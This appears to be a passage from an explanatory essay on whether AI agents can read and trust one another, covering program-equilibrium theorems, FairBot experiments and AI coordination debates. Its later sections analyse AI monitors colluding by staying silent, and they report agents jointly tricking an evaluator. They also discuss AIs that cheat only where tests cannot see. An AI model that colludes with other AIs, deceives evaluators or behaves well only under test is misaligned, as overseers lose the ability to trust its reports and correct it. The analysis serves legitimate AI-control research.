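B has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit and any belief that program might receive, B could substitute another program that looks the same to A and takes any action B likes. In their main theorem, Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which each submits a definite program have exactly the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game, which in the deal means that both players cheat.

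To prove this, suppose there were an equilibrium in which both cooperate. B could swap its program for one that looks the same to A but defects. A's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still cooperate, and B would get 3 instead of 2. B would therefore gain by changing only its own program, so the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium.

A can therefore know a great deal about B, including its training data, its architecture and the language it thinks in, and still have no basis for a deal if an honest B and a cheating B could share all of these. A could also cooperate safely while knowing almost nothing about B, provided that what it does see would change if B meant to cheat.

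Duclaux and colleagues apply this to testing. If A sees only how B behaves on a set of test inputs, B can do anything on other inputs without being detected. Tests can therefore deter cheating only if B can't tell a test from a real situation. The theorem doesn't cover an interpreter that catches some deviations and misses others, like the one in the opening example, because a deviation that is sometimes caught isn't undetectable.

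They ran experiments with eight programs to see how much transparency cooperation needs, using the same payoffs as the deal between A and B. The programs included ones that always cooperate or always defect, one modelled on tit for tat, a FairBot with a limit on proof length, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate and get 2 in the first group, and always defect and get 0 in the second. The third is a single equilibrium in which the players choose among three programs at random, cooperate with each other 11 times in 18, and average 1.5. FairBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it at least one time in nine in those equilibria.

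Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. With full transparency, every population ended in full cooperation. FairBot sometimes took over the whole population, but it usually shared it with the program that always cooperates and the one modelled on tit for tat. Those two are safe only among cooperative programs, because others on the list can exploit them. With three other lists of programs, populations reached full cooperation every time on two and 97.5% of the time on the longest, which had ten programs.

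They then limited how well the programs could identify each other, using two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals made it hard to distinguish programs that act alike against most opponents, and syntactic signals made it hard to distinguish programs with similar code. They measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes.

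Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency with either kind of signal. Below the threshold, nearly all populations ended in defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling.

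These thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates for real agents. A transparency of 0.48 doesn't mean that A reads B correctly 48% of the time. The programs came from a short list that everyone knew, and none was designed to look like another. That probably explains why similar code was such a good signal here, when it misled so many entrants in the tournaments between people's programs. If someone added a program that always defects but looks exactly like FairBot to the other players, a player could profit by switching from FairBot to the lookalike, and the players' cooperation would collapse. Duclaux and colleagues also don't claim that more transparency always allows more cooperation, because a change in what programs can observe can change their behavior in other ways.

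### The cost of proving that a search failed

Duclaux and colleagues settle a question that Critch's group had left open, at least for one exact set of proof rules. They show that when FairBot meets CupodBot, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, as Critch's group had guessed. CupodBot is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged throughout, and in these rules, exchanging the two words turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways when they meet. Since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, FairBot must be the one that defects.

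Some other pairings remain unresolved. One is FairBot against a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, and cooperates otherwise. This program will cooperate with FairBot, since FairBot isn't CupodBot. But FairBot will cooperate only if it can prove this, which requires proving that the other program's search fails. If both programs consider proofs of up to k symbols, FairBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that a search through all proofs within the same limit finds nothing.

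Such a proof doesn't always exist. Suppose a program searches for a proof that it will defect against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, which would make the proven statement false, and sound rules don't allow proofs of false statements. The search therefore fails and the program defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure short enough for that search to find, the program would have found a proof that it defects, but it didn't. So proving that a search failed can take more computation than the search itself.

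Nobody knows how much more. For the unresolved pairings, the answer depends on how long a proof a set of rules needs to show that no proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction from those rules. The length must be at least some fixed positive power of n, but whether about n symbols are enough is an open problem. The main experiments assume that FairBot fails to find the proofs it needs in these cases. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation when transparency was complete.

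An agent could easily be honest without A being able to prove it. Suppose B keeps a deal because it looked for a reason to cheat and found none. A might fully understand that B's honesty depends on this failed search and still be unable to prove, within its own limits, that B is honest.

### One promise, or trustworthiness in general

A can more easily find out whether B will keep one promise than whether B is trustworthy in general. If the deal is for twelve shipments on fixed dates, A only needs to know whether B will make those twelve shipments on time, and it doesn't matter to A if B cheats everyone else.

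Long deals are different because no contract covers everything that could come up. When something unforeseen happens, A depends on how B generally tends to treat its partners. That tendency has to hold in situations neither has thought of, so A can't check it case by case, and there is no agreed test for it.

B may also object to a general reading because it would expose secrets unrelated to the deal. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests a workaround for an agent with a weakness that full disclosure would reveal. The two agents make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them send back only the information needed to reach a bargain. Someone still has to ensure that the copies are faithful and that no other information leaks.

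Even a single promise can be vague. Suppose B promises not to undermine A, and later sells spare computing power to A's main rival. B may consider this ordinary business while A considers it cheating. Even if A had read B perfectly beforehand, it would have found no plan to cheat, because B planned nothing that it considered cheating.

Vagueness of this kind limits what accurate reading can achieve. Suppose every subject believes it is acting honestly, but in 1% of deals it does something that A counts as a betrayal. If A loses 1,000 from each betrayal and gains 2 from every other deal, it loses about 8 per deal on average, even though it never misread anyone. A gains on average only if such misunderstandings occur in fewer than one deal in 501.

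One remedy is to replace the vague promise with conditions that both can check, such as dates, quantities and a list of forbidden customers. This makes a certificate possible, but B can meet every condition and still ruin A. Another is for A and B to each classify a random sample of imagined situations as cheating or not, and compare their answers before signing. If they agreed on all of about 1,500 cases, A could be 95% confident that they differ in fewer than one case in 500, provided that the sample resembles what will happen and B gives its real opinion. A could use its interpreter to check whether B's answers are sincere.

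A could also look for signs that B expects A to object, without having to define cheating. An agent that plans to betray A probably has some idea of how A would react, and a reason to hide the plan. But honest negotiators also keep secrets, such as the lowest price they would accept, and this approach would miss a B that harms A without realising that A would mind. Still, it gives A something to search for when nobody can specify the property A cares about, and A and B can negotiate over borderline findings before either signs.

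### Would advanced AIs trust one another?

Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, thinks AIs will probably coordinate much more easily than people do, and on a larger scale. For example, they might merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions, which are numerical descriptions of their preferences. Building a shared successor, discussed earlier, would have a similar effect.

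The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely alongside far more capable robots if both were subject to the same laws, because the robots would need those laws to keep the peace among themselves. Wei Dai concludes that if AIs can merge, they won't need laws for that, so people can't count on sharing the protection. Dai also concludes that a safety measure may put an AI at a disadvantage if it makes merging harder. For example, an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't.

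In *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, Jonathan Paulson (2023) questions whether they would. He points out that AIs increasingly seem unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and without these, talk of combining AIs' utility functions makes little more sense than talk of combining people's. He compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Running a copy of another AI to see what it does requires a secure place to run it, which may be as hard for AIs to build as for people.

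MRI scans reveal far less than full access would, but Paulson is right that everything depends on better interpretability. One defender replied that AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with explicit values, because these make an agent harder to manipulate and easier to coordinate with. Another expected sufficiently intelligent AIs to see the benefits of coordination and overcome the obstacles. That may be true, but it assumes the answer to the question. Greater intelligence also makes an agent better at deception, and no one has shown whether this ability improves faster than the ability to interpret other agents.

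*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines the related assumption that very capable AIs would avoid conflicts that leave all of them worse off. In his part of the series, Clifton describes three ways rational agents can end up in such a conflict.

Three problems can lead to conflict between two agents, A and B. The first is private information. A may attack because it thinks B will probably give in, when B is willing to fight. Accurate reading would help A see this. The second is an inability to commit. If B will soon be much stronger, A may attack now because B can't bind itself not to exploit its strength later. Reading helps only if it shows that B's commitment will hold. The third is miscoordination. If A and B have each committed to accepting no less than 60% of the benefits of a deal, it is too late for them to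 reach one, even if each can read the other's commitment perfectly.

Clifton also gives reasons why capable AIs might not solve the first two problems. Early on, an AI that spends time making itself readable could fall dangerously far behind its rivals. AIs might also be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other. And running resource-intensive simulations of a huge AI civilisation may be the only way to discover how willing it is to fight.

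A partial improvement in trust could do harm. If agents become better at making credible commitments, they may use this ability to make threats, and some of those threats will lead to fighting. Clifton suggests that agents commit in advance to a fallback bargaining procedure in case their first commitments clash, and to another in case the fallbacks clash. This seems more promising than relying on more accurate reading, because neither agent has to know beforehand what the other will demand.

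### Trust without reading

People usually do business without knowing each other's reasoning. They look at past behaviour, start with small deals and rely on courts, and AIs could do the same.

A track record, like a set of random tests, is good evidence that an agent is not a careless cheat, but it is no evidence against a patient one, which would keep every small promise and wait to cheat on an important deal.

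B also has a reason to behave if it expects future deals. Suppose cheating gets B 3 once and ends the relationship, while staying honest gets it 2 now and 2 in each later deal. B does better by staying honest if the chance of another deal each time is more than one in three, even if A can't read B at all. But this fails when B knows which deal is the last, or when the betrayal would leave A unable to refuse anything.

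Dividing a deal into stages can greatly lower the required accuracy. Suppose A gains 2 if B keeps the deal and loses 1,000 if B betrays it. If they split the deal into 1,000 equal stages and A stops at the first sign of cheating, A can lose at most 1. Then, as in the earlier case, any interpreter is good enough if half of all subjects are honest. This works for shipments and payments, provided that A notices each betrayal at once, but not for handing over a weapon or for a betrayal that comes to light only years later.

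Enforcement changes B's incentives. If B leaves a deposit worth more than 1 with a third party and forfeits it by cheating, B gets less from cheating than the 2 it would get by honouring the deal. A no longer has to predict B, but somebody has to decide whether B cheated, which is again difficult because the promise is vague. A and B must also both trust the third party, which leads towards the regress of supervisors described earlier. Punishment may be harder to carry out against AIs than against people, because software can copy itself to places that no enforcer can reach.

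If AIs remain unable to read each other's reasoning reliably, they would need something like laws, contrary to what Wei Dai expects. Those laws might not protect people, since the AIs could write them to cover only themselves.

### When people depend on one AI's account of another

Suppose people can't read B and ask A whether B is safe. They face all of A's difficulties in reading B, and must also judge whether A is telling the truth. If half of the possible Bs are cheats and a betrayal means a loss of 1,000, then even if A reads B perfectly, its answer is useless to them unless the chance that it would cover for a cheat is below 0.2%. So they can't be more confident in B than they are in A.

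Cooperation between A and B has been the aim so far, but it is a danger when one AI is meant to monitor the other. Many proposals for keeping AI under control use one AI to criticise or monitor another, and they fail if the two collude. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their paper with this problem in mind. If each AI would gain by reporting the other, but both prefer that neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating means staying silent. The experiments therefore suggest that AIs able to see more of each other will find it easier to collude.

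Duclaux and colleagues mention an incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. This shows that AI agents can cooperate against the people testing them, but it doesn't show that they do so by reading each other's code.

People could respond by making the transparency one-sided. A proof in the appendix of the same paper shows that when only one player can deviate undetected, that player must, in equilibrium, be doing what is best for itself given the other's action. So if A can read B but B can learn nothing about A, and A gains by reporting, silence on both sides isn't an equilibrium, because B can't make its own silence depend on A's. Keeping B ignorant would be difficult in practice. If A and B are copies of one model, B already knows most of what there is to know about A. The argument also assumes that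 A wants the reward for reporting more than it wants whatever B wants.

Testing A on planted cheats would help, as long as A can't tell the planted cheats from real ones. People could also ask several AIs that can't communicate, although AIs with similar training may make the same mistakes or have the same reason to lie.

It is safer to ask A for something that people can check without trusting A. For example, the proofs in Duclaux and colleagues' paper rest on roughly 159,000 lines of code in Lean, a language for formal proofs, and AI agents built on Anthropic's models wrote most of that code. Nobody has to trust those agents, because a program called the Lean kernel checks the proof of every theorem. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, since the kernel can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem means what people think it means. If A offered a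 proof that B won't cheat, people would still have to check that they could accept its definition of cheating.
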